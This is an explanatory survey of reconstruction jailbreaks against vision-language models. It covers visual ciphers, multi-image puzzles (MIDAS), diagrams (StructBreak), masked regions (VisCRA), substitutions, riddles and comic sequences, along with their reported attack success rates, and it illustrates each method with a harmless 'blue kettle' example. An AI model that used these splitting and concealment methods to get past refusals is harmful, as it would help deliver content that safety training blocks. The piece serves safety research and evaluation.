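# Jailbreaks that use a model's visual reasoning to reconstruct a harmful request

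## How vision-language models refuse, and how a split request gets past refusal

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People use these models to read scanned documents, answer questions about photographs and work through diagrams. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

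A reconstruction jailbreak exploits a model's skill with images. The attacker divides or disguises a forbidden request so that each part of the input looks harmless, and the harmful request appears only when the model combines or decodes the parts. The attack can work because of what the model receives when someone uploads a picture and what it learned when its developers trained it to refuse.

### From pixels to tokens

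A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it handles as lists of numbers called vectors, and it writes by predicting one token after another. A picture contains no tokens, so a vision-language model needs extra parts to process it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) names three components of a typical vision-language model: a visual encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a language model that does most of the reasoning, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors.

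The encoder first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. The encoder averages neighbouring patches down to a grid of 16 by 16, and a final step converts these 256 vectors to the width the language model expects, producing the picture's visual tokens. Other models keep more detail. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, turns the same picture into 784 tokens.

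In Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, the vectors then enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The model never has to turn the picture into a sentence that a text filter could check. It can also read words inside a picture, because developers train it to. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the Qwen team collected 30 million samples to improve how well the model reads text in real-world images.

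### What safety training teaches

Models are trained to refuse, and the simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model prompts paired with the responses they want, and adjust its parameters to make each token of those responses more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual training data as a mixture of ordinary instructions with ordinary answers and toxic prompts with refusals. It cites work from 2023 which found that making about 5% of the data refusal pairs was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *RISA* (2026) traces later methods from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on demonstrations and on human rankings of its outputs, to models that learn from responses they have criticised and revised themselves.

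A model trained on refusal pairs learns to refuse partly on the basis of wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal triggers as linguistic cues in the training data that elicit a refusal. Some of these cues are harmless in themselves, and the researchers use this to explain why some models refuse innocent questions that resemble harmful ones. By the same mechanism, a model should be less likely to refuse a harmful request if an attacker removes the cues from the text.

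Wording can determine whether a model refuses a request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the same technical information about a fireworks material in two wordings. The model answered the wording that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. The researchers attribute this to training that centres on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to score the answer instead, multiplying helpfulness by safety, so a plainly unsafe answer earns no reward however useful it is.

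Standard training methods don't fully solve refusal even in text-only models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three text models. No method achieved all three goals of spreading refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserving general ability, and keeping refusal open to small corrections.

A vision-language model mostly inherits its refusals from the text model inside it. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, say this is because unsafe examples that combine pictures and text are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences. When they took an internal refusal signal from text prompts and amplified it in three vision-language models, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at most of the layers they tried. But safety training on text does not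 always carry over to the same intent conveyed in images, a failure researchers call the cross-modal alignment gap.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. A vision-language model trained to do this is called a multimodal reasoning model, and Qwen3-VL comes in versions with and without this training. The written steps give developers more material for safety training. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses them. Developers add a written safety policy to a prompt, record the model's reasoning and answer, discard the unsafe answers, and train on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. The model learns to use the policy in its reasoning even when the prompt doesn't include it. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) adds a review stage, in which a vision-language model checks its first answer against a policy. On an attack that encodes requests in images,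 the first answers tended to be unsafe and the revised ones complied with the policy, though the only evidence is example responses.

The same steps also give a model room to piece a scattered request together, and reasoning models may be more exposed for that reason.

### How researchers count a successful jailbreak

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge, either a person or a model, decides that the tested model complied. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, used GPT-4 as the judge and found its verdicts about as good as those of three engineers. *SafeBench* (2024) uses several language models that deliberate like a jury. Unlike a judge, which grades answers after a test, a guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's input or output for harmful content during use and can block a message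 before it arrives.

A model can fail to comply without refusing. Sometimes it misreads the picture or loses track of the task, and gives a harmless answer to a different question. Liu and colleagues found that some models looked safe only for this reason. IDEFICS, an early open model, stayed safe by producing text unrelated to the query, while LLaVA-1.5, another open model, seldom refused anything. They therefore reported a refusal rate alongside the ASR. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, grade each response as refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or compliance.

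### The early image attacks

Attackers were splitting requests before they began using images. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a text-only version in which the attacker breaks a malicious message into pieces, none of which sets off a filter, and the language model rejoins them.

Some of the first attacks through images left the harmful instruction in plain text and optimised the image instead. An attacker with access to a model's internals can compute pixel changes that mean nothing to a person but push the model towards compliance. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single such image could get a model to follow many different harmful instructions.

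FigStep, which Gong and colleagues released in 2023, needs no such access. It puts the harmful instruction in an image of text, which the model reads, instead of in the text prompt. MM-SafetyBench, from the same year, moves only the phrase that reveals the harmful intent. The image shows the written phrase, an illustration of it, or both, and the accompanying question refers to what the image shows. Liu and colleagues assembled 5,040 such pairs in 13 categories and tested them on 12 models. For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average ASR rose from 41.01% with text-only prompts to 72.14% with images that combined the illustration and the written phrase.

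That average includes five categories on politics or professional advice, where the benchmark marks an ordinary opinion or a missing disclaimer as unsafe. In those categories, the model already failed between 79% and 95% of the time without any picture. In the eight categories that cover plainly harmful content, it failed on average about 11% of the time with text alone and about 56% with the combined picture. For these requests, which matter most, the picture raises the failure rate by more than the overall average suggests, but the rate itself is lower.

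HADES, which Li and colleagues presented in 2024, hides and amplifies the malicious intent in elaborately crafted images.

Liu and colleagues suspect that moving a phrase into a picture helps an attacker because a relevant picture activates the parts of the model that link vision to language, which developers usually train without safety data. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) examined Qwen2-VL on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench images and found that in successful attacks the visual tokens lay further from the language model's representations of unsafe concepts than in attacks that the model resisted. This finding is consistent with Liu and colleagues' explanation, but it is a correlation in one model.

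The weakness may also have been easy to fix. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that simple fine-tuning on text was enough to handle several widely used multimodal safety tests, including MM-SafetyBench. Perhaps the reworded questions still followed a recognisable pattern, or the retrained models refused more requests of every kind. Azulay and colleagues, citing a 2024 evaluation, note that attacks that use text in images have been growing less effective against leading models.

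In all of these attacks, the text or the image alone usually reveals the harm. The noise attacks leave the request in the text, FigStep writes it legibly in the image, and HADES uses openly harmful images. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rates image and text separately by how well each conceals the intent. An image rates low if it shows open harm with explicit lettering, medium if it shows harmful objects without the lettering, and high if it is neutral and becomes harmful only beside a particular text. HADES images rate low, and MM-SafetyBench images rate low or medium. A reconstruction jailbreak aims for a high rating on both image and text. The boundary between reconstruction jailbreaks and the other attacks is not sharp, since MM-SafetyBench also asks the model to put a phrase from the image into a question that lacks it, but its images alone would often alarm a reader.

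### Why each part looks harmless

Suppose a rule forbids discussing blue kettles. Of 10,000 messages, 1,000 mention "blue", 500 mention "kettle", and 5 mention both and so break the rule. Only 0.5% of the messages that mention "blue" are violations, as are 1% of those that mention "kettle". Neither rate is high enough to justify blocking messages for one word, since blocking every message that mentions "kettle" would stop 495 harmless messages to catch 5. If a filter checked for both words, every message it blocked would break the rule.

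The two words can instead be split between the text and the image. The text asks how to descale a kettle in the colour shown, and the picture is a plain blue square. Kettles and blue squares are both everyday subjects, so a filter that screens text and image separately is back at the earlier figures of 1% and 0.5%. This is why filters that check a single part fail against such inputs. Training on text has a similar problem. If the model learned to refuse from examples that contained the words "blue kettle", nothing in this input matches them.

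To give a useful answer, though, the model has to combine the two. A reasoning model may even write down that the question is about a blue kettle. The complete forbidden request is then in the model's context in plain words, and it could still refuse.

### Recovery and compliance

A reconstruction jailbreak succeeds only if the model recovers the request and then complies with it. In symbols:

ASR = P(model recovers the request) × P(model complies, given that it has recovered it)

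This is the ordinary rule for the chance that two things both happen. It holds for a single attempt if the model must recover the request before it can comply, which is not the case when the text alone reveals the request.

Very different models can have the same ASR. A model that recovers 40% of the requests and complies with 75% of those has an ASR of 30%, and so does a model that recovers all of them and complies with 30%. The second model refuses most of the requests it recovers, while the first model's ASR is no higher largely because it reads the images poorly. If its developers improved the first model's vision without changing its safety training, its ASR could rise towards 75%.

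Shi and colleagues tested 17 models on 3,801 image-text pairs, and their results show how much the chance of recovery can vary. One of their measures was the relevance rate, which is how often an answer grasped and addressed the query. With the text at its most innocuous, this rate fell from 93% to 50.8% as the images went from openly harmful to neutral. Relevance is only a rough proxy for recovery, but a fall of that size means that many harmless answers to well-hidden requests come from models that did not understand the request. Shi and colleagues also suggest that attackers may do better with an image that only partly hides the intent, because the model then stays on the subject. This is what we would expect from the identity, since better hiding can lower both the chance of refusal and the chance of recovery.

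### Decoding and inference

Models recover hidden requests by decoding or by inference. In decoding, the input supplies a rule for recovering the request. A message about the blue kettle might arrive in code with its key, and anyone who applied the key correctly would get the same words. In inference, the input only implies the request, and the model fills in the rest from what it knows about the world. A picture might show a tea tray with cups, milk and a tall object hidden under a cloth, with a question about that object but nothing that identifies it. Azulay and colleagues include both methods when they describe attacks that "encode or imply" a forbidden intent, and a single attack can combine them.

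A model that decodes the request can misread a symbol or lose its place in the key. These errors are more likely with longer codes and often garble the result. A model that infers the request can settle on another equally plausible reading and give a fluent, harmless answer about the wrong subject.

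## Requests the model must decode: ciphers, puzzles and diagrams

A decoding attack is easier to study than an attack that relies on inference because it includes a rule for recovering the request. A researcher can compare the decoded text with the original request, and can give the model the same encoded request as text instead of an image to see what the image adds.

### Symbols read with a key

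Azulay and colleagues tested four attacks, including a visual cipher that uses two pictures. The first is a key that pairs symbols with words, and the second shows the request as a row of those symbols. In the accompanying text, the attacker presents the task as reading a symbol language and asks the model to decode the row and then carry out the request.

Suppose a user wants to know how to descale a blue kettle, despite the rule against discussing them. In the key, a green circle might stand for "kettle" and a striped square for "blue". Other shapes might stand for the rest of the request's words and for a few words it doesn't use. The second picture contains only shapes, and the text mentions neither kettles nor colours, so a filter that checks only the text would flag nothing. A filter that could also read the key would find "blue" and "kettle" in a vocabulary list, but the key alone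 wouldn't show which of the listed words the request uses or in what order.

The model matches each symbol in the row to its entry in the key and writes "How do I descale a blue kettle?" Its answer now begins with the forbidden request, and the attack succeeds if the model then explains descaling. If it misreads the striped square as "black" and explains how to descale a black kettle, the result counts as a misunderstanding.

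Azulay and colleagues built a text version of the cipher to find out how much the pictures contribute. It swaps each word for an invented one and prints the key as text, with the same kind of instructions. They ran both versions on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful test requests, and made five attempts at each request. Their main figures are best-of-5 scores, which count an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

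| Model | Text, one attempt | Visual, one attempt | Text, best of 5 | Visual, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5 | 62.3 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4 | 62.9 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a large gap between pictures and text. Out of 159 requests, the visual cipher succeeded on 65 and the text cipher on 17. On Gemini 3 Flash, the visual cipher succeeded on 155 and the text cipher on 142, a smaller gain because the text cipher already worked on most requests. The difference on GPT-5.2, 13 against 9, is too small to support a conclusion. On Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the visual cipher did no better than the text one. These results are good evidence of a cross-modal alignment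 gap in one model and weaker evidence in a second. Success depended far more on the model than on whether the cipher used pictures or text, since the visual cipher succeeded on nearly every request with Gemini 3 Flash and on about one in twelve with GPT-5.2.

The pictures also had two opposing effects that the ASR does not separate. They made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to recover the request, but more likely to comply when it did. Across all attempts, the model refused 95.2% of the text ciphers and misunderstood 0.6%. It refused only 45.8% of the visual ones but misunderstood 37.2%, so harmless errors replaced most of the lost refusals. Excluding the misunderstandings, it complied fully with about 4% of the text ciphers and about 21% of the visual ones, or about five times the rate. This is only a rough estimate of compliance after recovery, because a model can refuse a suspicious puzzle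 without having solved it.

Qwen3-VL-32B's ASR similarly barely changed, because two shifts nearly cancelled out. Its refusals fell from 33.0% with text to 20.3% with pictures, while its misunderstandings rose from 2.0% to 12.8%. A model can therefore be less likely to refuse the visual version even when its ASR is about the same on both.

The gap between the visual and text ciphers also depends on the subject of the request. Nearly half of the visual cipher's extra successes on Claude Haiku 4.5 came from cybercrime, where it succeeded on 24 of 33 requests and the text cipher on 2. For misinformation, each cipher succeeded on 9 of 27. On GPT-5.2, 11 of the visual cipher's 13 successes concerned misinformation, and none concerned chemical and biological harm, harassment or illegal activities.

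The code itself may not matter on Claude Haiku 4.5. Azulay and colleagues also ran FigStep, which uses no code, and with the same scoring it reached 45.9% on this model, slightly more than the cipher. The weakness may therefore extend to harmful requests in images generally. On Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, FigStep reached only 10.1%, while both ciphers reached about 90% or more. Gemini seems to refuse harmful requests that it can read directly but comply with those it has to decode, whether the code is text or pictures.

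In *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the harmful request in an image's pixel data without visibly changing the image. They reported success within five attempts on 91.20% of HADES requests with GPT-4o and 95.07% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Fragments spread over several puzzles

Two early attacks instead break up the request and rely on the model to reassemble it. HIMRD, from 2024, splits the harmful content between the text and the image so that neither contains all of it. SI-Attack, from early 2025, shuffles both the text and the image.

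HIMRD and SI-Attack now serve mainly as points of comparison. *MIDAS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reran both on requests from HADES. HIMRD succeeded on 40.10% of the requests with GPT-4o and 8.80% with GPT-5-Chat, and SI-Attack on 8.10% and 1.64%. The team had a competing attack and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully as their inventors would have.

The competing attack, *MIDAS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses more images and takes more work. The attacker replaces the few words that make the request harmful with blanks, cuts each word into fragments, and makes the fragments the solutions to small visual puzzles spread over several images. In the kettle example, one puzzle might yield "ket" and another "tle". The model solves the puzzles, fills in the blanks and answers the completed question.

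The text in MIDAS contains the blanks, but it also gives the model a role to play and presses it to comply. Text-only jailbreaks often do the same, so some of MIDAS's success may not depend on images.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tested MIDAS on 249 HADES requests, an official small subset of MM-SafetyBench, and 50 requests from AdvBench, an older text collection. They tried each request once. A judge model rated from 0 to 5 how far each answer went towards fulfilling the harmful request, and ratings of 3 or higher counted as success. The first four models in the table are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through their developers' services. The figures are ASR in per cent.

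| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 93.34 | 99.16 | 90.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.55 | 92.17 | 97.96 |
| GPT-4o | 61.49 | 61.07 | 80.00 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 72.18 | 81.54 | 64.00 |
| QVQ-Max | 94.24 | 98.65 | 95.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.36 | not reported | not reported |
| InternVL-2.5 | 59.44 | not reported | not reported |

MIDAS's headline figure of 81.46% is the unweighted average of the twelve scores for the closed models, so the 50 AdvBench requests count as much as the 249 from HADES. It also falls between the averages for Google's two models, about 93%, and OpenAI's two, about 70%. GPT-5-Chat was more vulnerable than GPT-4o on HADES and MM-SafetyBench but less vulnerable on AdvBench, where the 16-point gap amounts to about eight requests. One AdvBench score, 97.96%, isn't possible with 50 requests. It matches 48 successes out of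 49, so at least one request apparently went unscored.

Even the lowest of these scores is far above FigStep's in the same tests, which never passed 21% on any of the four closed models. These models therefore resist most of the requests when an image shows them legibly. We can't tell from the scores why MIDAS sometimes failed, because the rating scale has no separate grade for misunderstanding. GPT-4o's 61% on HADES could mean that the model refused often or that it got many puzzles wrong.

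The team removed parts of the attack one at a time and tested what remained on GPT-4o to see which parts matter. This test almost certainly used the 50 AdvBench requests. The paper's text lists HADES as the benchmark, but the results caption lists AdvBench, and the full attack's 80% matches GPT-4o's AdvBench score.

| Version of MIDAS | ASR on GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 80 |
| Harmful words left whole | 70 |
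| Role and pressure removed | 59 |
| One image instead of several | 50 |
| Puzzles removed | 22 |

The puzzles contributed most to the attack's success. Without them, its success rate fell by 58 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. Cutting the words into fragments, the step that gives the attack its name ("multi-image dispersion"), made the least difference. It added 10 points, or five requests out of 50, which chance alone could produce. Splitting up a harmful word is apparently unnecessary if the model has to solve a puzzle to find it.

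The losses add up to 119 points, but the full attack scored only 80, so the parts depend on one another and the losses can't be read as shares of the attack's success. The test also doesn't show how the puzzles help. They might hide the harmful words until the model has started on the task, which is part of the explanation that Liu, Jia and colleagues favour, or they might make the input look like a game. Removing the role and the pressure lowered the success rate by 21 points, which confirms that ordinary persuasion contributes too. The remaining 59% is still a high rate for requests that GPT-4o never answered when FigStep presented them.

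### Requests laid out as diagrams

A diagram can disguise a request without a cipher or a puzzle. Its boxes contain short phrases, and its arrows show how the phrases fit together. In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a harmful request into such a diagram. They first place the request in a respectable setting, such as a question at an academic conference. The language model then expands it into a large network of linked boxes. The tested model receives the picture and a text prompt asking it to analyse the diagram and answer the question it contains.

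In the kettle example, separate boxes might mention limescale, a kitchen appliance, a colour and a cleaning step, with arrows leading from the problem to the remedy. A reader could reconstruct the question by following the arrows. The arrows are a looser rule than a cipher key because the model must still judge what question the whole diagram represents, so StructBreak falls between decoding and inference.

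Luo and colleagues took 100 requests, ten from each of ten categories, from the SafeBench collection released with FigStep. (A different benchmark, which uses a jury of models, has the same name.) They allowed up to three attempts per diagram and stopped at the first success, so the results are best-of-3 scores. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted one as a success only if it contained no refusal, broke the safety policy and addressed the original request. The table compares the diagrams with simpler ways of presenting the same requests.

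| Model | Original request (%) | Rewritten, as text (%) | Rewritten, as an image of text (%) | StructBreak diagram (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 60 | 57 | 93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29 | 38 | 43 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 38 | 42 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19 | 49 | 70 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 55 | 29 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 70 | 77 | 97 |
| Average | 27.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 92.0 |

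More than a quarter of the original requests succeeded with no disguise. Much of that figure probably comes from three of the ten categories, legal, financial and health advice, which models often give readily. These categories affect the diagram results less. Without them, StructBreak still succeeded on 65 of 70 requests with GPT-5, 63 with GPT-4o and 54 with Claude Sonnet 4, the three models with published results by category.

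The respectable setting alone raised the average from 27.7% to 51.7%. Turning the rewritten text into a picture raised it only slightly, to 53.0%, though the change helped on Qwen2.5-VL and hurt on Claude Sonnet 4. The fairest measure of the diagram's contribution is therefore the increase from 53.0% to 92.0%, rather than the full increase from 27.7%.

Even this comparison favours the diagrams somewhat, because the team had the language model revise diagrams that failed in a trial run and then tried again. They describe no such revision for the typed versions. The trials used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL, three of the six models in the final test. Those three averaged 94.3% in that test, and the other three averaged 89.7%. So the revisions did not simply fit the diagrams to the models used in the trials, although they may have made the diagrams stronger in general.

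Three researchers from the team's laboratory checked the judge's verdicts on 300 responses, 50 from each model, and disagreed about success in only one case. They also found no explicit refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted about a fifth of the attacks in that sample, so those responses must have missed the harmful question or dealt with it harmlessly. A low ASR on this attack would therefore be weak evidence that a model had recognised the danger.

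The visual cipher reached 8.2% on GPT-5.2 and StructBreak reached 95% on GPT-5, but the tests used different models and requests, so they don't show that diagrams work better than ciphers. The newer model may be safer, the HarmBench requests may be harder, or the diagram may be the stronger attack.

To see what made the diagrams work, Luo and colleagues also altered them for 50 of the requests. Colours and backgrounds hardly mattered. Very low resolution cut the ASR by between 44 and 68 points, as we would expect, since a model can't comply with a request it can't read. In a smaller test with 20 requests, making the accompanying text plainer changed the result by at most one request per model. Pairing the rewritten text with unrelated photographs did not reproduce the effect.

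The researchers theorize that a complicated diagram takes up so much of the model's attention that little remains for safety. But when they cut the diagrams to about a quarter of their usual size, the ASR fell by only 2 to 4 points on four of the models. It fell by 14 points on GPT-5 and rose by 20 on Claude Sonnet 4. When they cut the diagrams to about an eighth of their usual size, the ASR fell by 30 to 74 points on 30 requests that still made sense at that size.

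Luo and colleagues conclude that a diagram needs a minimum complexity to overload the model. A simpler possible explanation is that a diagram with only a few boxes shows the request almost in plain view, so the model refuses it as it would refuse the same words in a sentence. Both explanations predict the collapse, but the rise on Claude Sonnet 4 fits the simpler one better, since a model failing from overload should have become safer when the diagram shrank.

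## Requests the model must infer: hidden regions, substitutes and relations between images

An attack that relies on inference makes the model work out missing parts of the request instead of decoding them with a key. A filter could therefore read every word in the input and name every object in the picture without finding the request. The attacker has to hide the request while still giving the model enough information to infer it. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, call this the tradeoff between reconstruction and concealment.

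### A covered part of the picture

The simplest way to make a model infer part of a request is to cover part of a picture. *VisCRA* (Sima, Cong and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) describes an attack that takes a picture of something harmful and covers the part most relevant to the request. It then asks the model in text to suggest what is hidden and to answer a question that depends on that suggestion.

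In the kettle example, the image might show a stove with steam rising from behind a patch, a blue lid on the counter and two empty cups. The model infers that the patch covers a blue kettle and explains how to descale it. Neither the text nor the visible part of the image contains a kettle, so the model has introduced the forbidden subject itself. If it infers a saucepan instead, it has misunderstood the request.

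Sima and colleagues decided to cover the harmful part of a picture after an experiment with uncovered ones. When they asked six models to describe openly harmful HADES pictures and reason through the request step by step, the attack success rate rose on all six. But sometimes a model described the harmful content in so much detail that it then refused. They argue that a patch keeps the description short, which makes a refusal less likely.

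The VisCRA paper compares its attack with the original HADES attack on all 750 HADES requests, and with the original MM-SafetyBench attack on 741 requests from six plainly harmful categories. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for the four closed models.

| Model | HADES, original attack | HADES, VisCRA | MM-SafetyBench, original attack | MM-SafetyBench, VisCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
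| GPT-4o | 9.60 | 56.60 | 6.88 | 45.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 31.06 | 66.00 | 56.42 | 76.48 |
| QVQ-Max | 40.13 | 66.27 | 40.62 | 68.56 |
| o4-mini | 0.40 | 11.73 | 1.48 | 9.58 |

The VisCRA paper's abstract reports attack success rates of 76.48% for Gemini, 68.56% for QVQ-Max and 56.60% for GPT-4o. The first two figures come from MM-SafetyBench and the third from HADES, so the abstract uses each model's better result. On HADES alone, the three models' rates are within 10 percentage points of one another. The abstract also leaves out o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model on which VisCRA succeeded with 88 of the 750 HADES requests (about 12%), compared with 3 for the original attack.

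Much of VisCRA's gain seems to come from asking the model to guess, wherever the patch is. In two HADES categories, self-harm and animals, the team kept the two-part question but placed the patch at random. On GPT-4o, the self-harm ASR was 6.67% with the original attack, 38.00% with a random patch and 53.33% with a well-placed one, so about two-thirds of the increase did not depend on covering the right region. On LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model, a well-placed patch without the two-part question raised the self-harm ASR from 18.67% to only 30.00%, while the full attack reached 68.67%.

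Patch size also affected the success rate. On a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL, the full attack succeeded on 64.67% of self-harm requests, but the rate fell to 55.33% with a smaller patch and 50.00% with a larger one. This fits the tradeoff, since a small patch leaves some of the harmful content visible and a large one removes the clues.

These results may not be a pure test of inference. HADES images contain text that helps convey the harmful intent, and the team left it visible at least when they compared patches, so a model may have read a clue to what the patch was hiding.

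### Objects and words that stand for something else

An attacker can also replace the harmful thing with something harmless instead of covering it. Azulay and colleagues tested two such attacks. In both, they replaced up to four revealing words in the request with placeholders, so the text might read "How do I descale X?", and the pictures had to show what X meant.

In object replacement, the picture shows a realistic scene with one object swapped for another. A loaf of bread might sit on a lit stove, with steam above it and a teapot beside it. The loaf is where a kettle belongs, so the model concludes that X means "kettle". In text replacement, the swapped item is a word in the picture, such as one on a sign or book cover. A children's book might have the title *Polly Put the Cabbage On*. A model that knows the nursery rhyme will understand "cabbage" as "kettle", although the word "kettle"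 appears nowhere.

The researchers compared both attacks with a single text version, which replaces the harmful thing's name with a harmless word in sentences about it. The model has to work out the original word.

They also tested analogy riddles, one for each placeholder. In a picture riddle, the first row might show a toaster beside a slice of toast, the next an oven beside a cake, and the last a blank beside a cup of tea. The answer could be a kettle, but a teapot would fit too. The text version describes similar analogies in words.

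All these tests used HarmBench requests and the same six models as the visual cipher. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Model | Replacement, text only | Object replaced in picture | Word replaced in picture | Riddles, text only | Riddles in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
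| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | not reported | 6.3 |

The replacement scores are best-of-5, but the riddle scores favor the attacker more, because the researchers prepared several candidate riddles for each placeholder, tried every combination, and counted a success if any worked. With three candidates for each of four placeholders, that would mean 81 combinations for one request. We can therefore compare the two riddle columns with each other, but not with the replacement columns.

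Whether replacement attacks worked better with pictures or text depended on the model. Both picture attacks beat the text version on the two Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did worse on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the attacks differed by only a few requests. The text replacement scores may be somewhat inflated, because the paper's appendix on this attack counts partial compliance as success, while the main text counts only full compliance.

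A model can resist decoding attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks that require it to infer the request. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the visual cipher succeeded on only 14.5% of requests, about a third of the rate for either replacement attack. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to the cipher, which succeeded on 97.5% of requests, than to replacing a word in a picture, which succeeded on 32.8%. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could misjudge how safe either model was.

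The results for riddles are more consistent. Text riddles succeeded more often than picture riddles on all five models with scores for both versions. Azulay and colleagues also divide the requests into six categories. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, text did better in 27 and tied with pictures in three. So models are not always easier to attack through images than through text. If a model has to work out an ambiguous clue, putting the clue in a picture can hurt the attack more than it helps.

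Azulay and colleagues attribute the gap between picture and text riddles to misunderstanding, and the results on Qwen3-VL-235B support this. The model misunderstood 70.4% of all attempts with picture riddles and 38.1% with text riddles. Excluding those misunderstandings, it complied fully with about 56% of the picture riddles and 55% of the text riddles. Pictures therefore seem to have made the model less likely to recover the request, but barely changed how often it complied when it did.

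Misunderstanding explains only part of the gap on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model misunderstood 37.1% of attempts with text riddles and 67.8% with pictures. Among the remaining attempts, it complied fully with about 35% of the text riddles and only 17% of the picture ones. With the cipher, however, pictures made the model about five times as likely to comply once misunderstandings were excluded. Whatever makes Claude Haiku 4.5 more compliant with a visual cipher doesn't seem to apply to pictures in general.

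Object replacement also failed for different reasons on different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 83.0% of the attempts and misunderstood 13.2%, while Qwen3-VL-235B refused 1.6% and misunderstood 64.2%. Better vision could therefore make Qwen much more vulnerable to this attack.

### Stories told across several pictures

A sequence of pictures can imply a request that no single picture contains. One picture might show a woman frowning at white flakes in her tea, the next a bottle of vinegar, and the last a clear cup of tea. If the user asks how she solved her problem, the model has to infer that she descaled something, probably a kettle.

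*Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling* (2025) introduced an attack that spreads a harmful request over the panels of a comic. Two months later, *VRSA* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, December 2025) presented a version that does more to make the story coherent. A language model chooses a plausible setting, divides the request into steps and rewrites any step that doesn't follow from the others. An image generator draws the steps. The tested model receives the drawings as one image, with a short caption for each and a text prompt to reason about the sequence.

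Zhao and colleagues used 350 requests from the SafeBench collection released with FigStep, 50 from each of seven categories. GPT-5-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a rating of 4 or more counted as success. The table compares the ASR, in per cent, of VRSA, FigStep and PRISM, an earlier attack that also uses a sequence of images. The first four models are closed.

| Model | FigStep | PRISM | VRSA |
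|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.57 | 41.14 | 61.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.86 | 51.43 | 62.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.00 | 41.71 | 52.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.86 | 50.86 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.43 | 61.14 | 70.29 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 39.14 | 50.00 | 66.29 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 55.71 | 68.57 | 70.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.29 | 70.86 | 76.57 |

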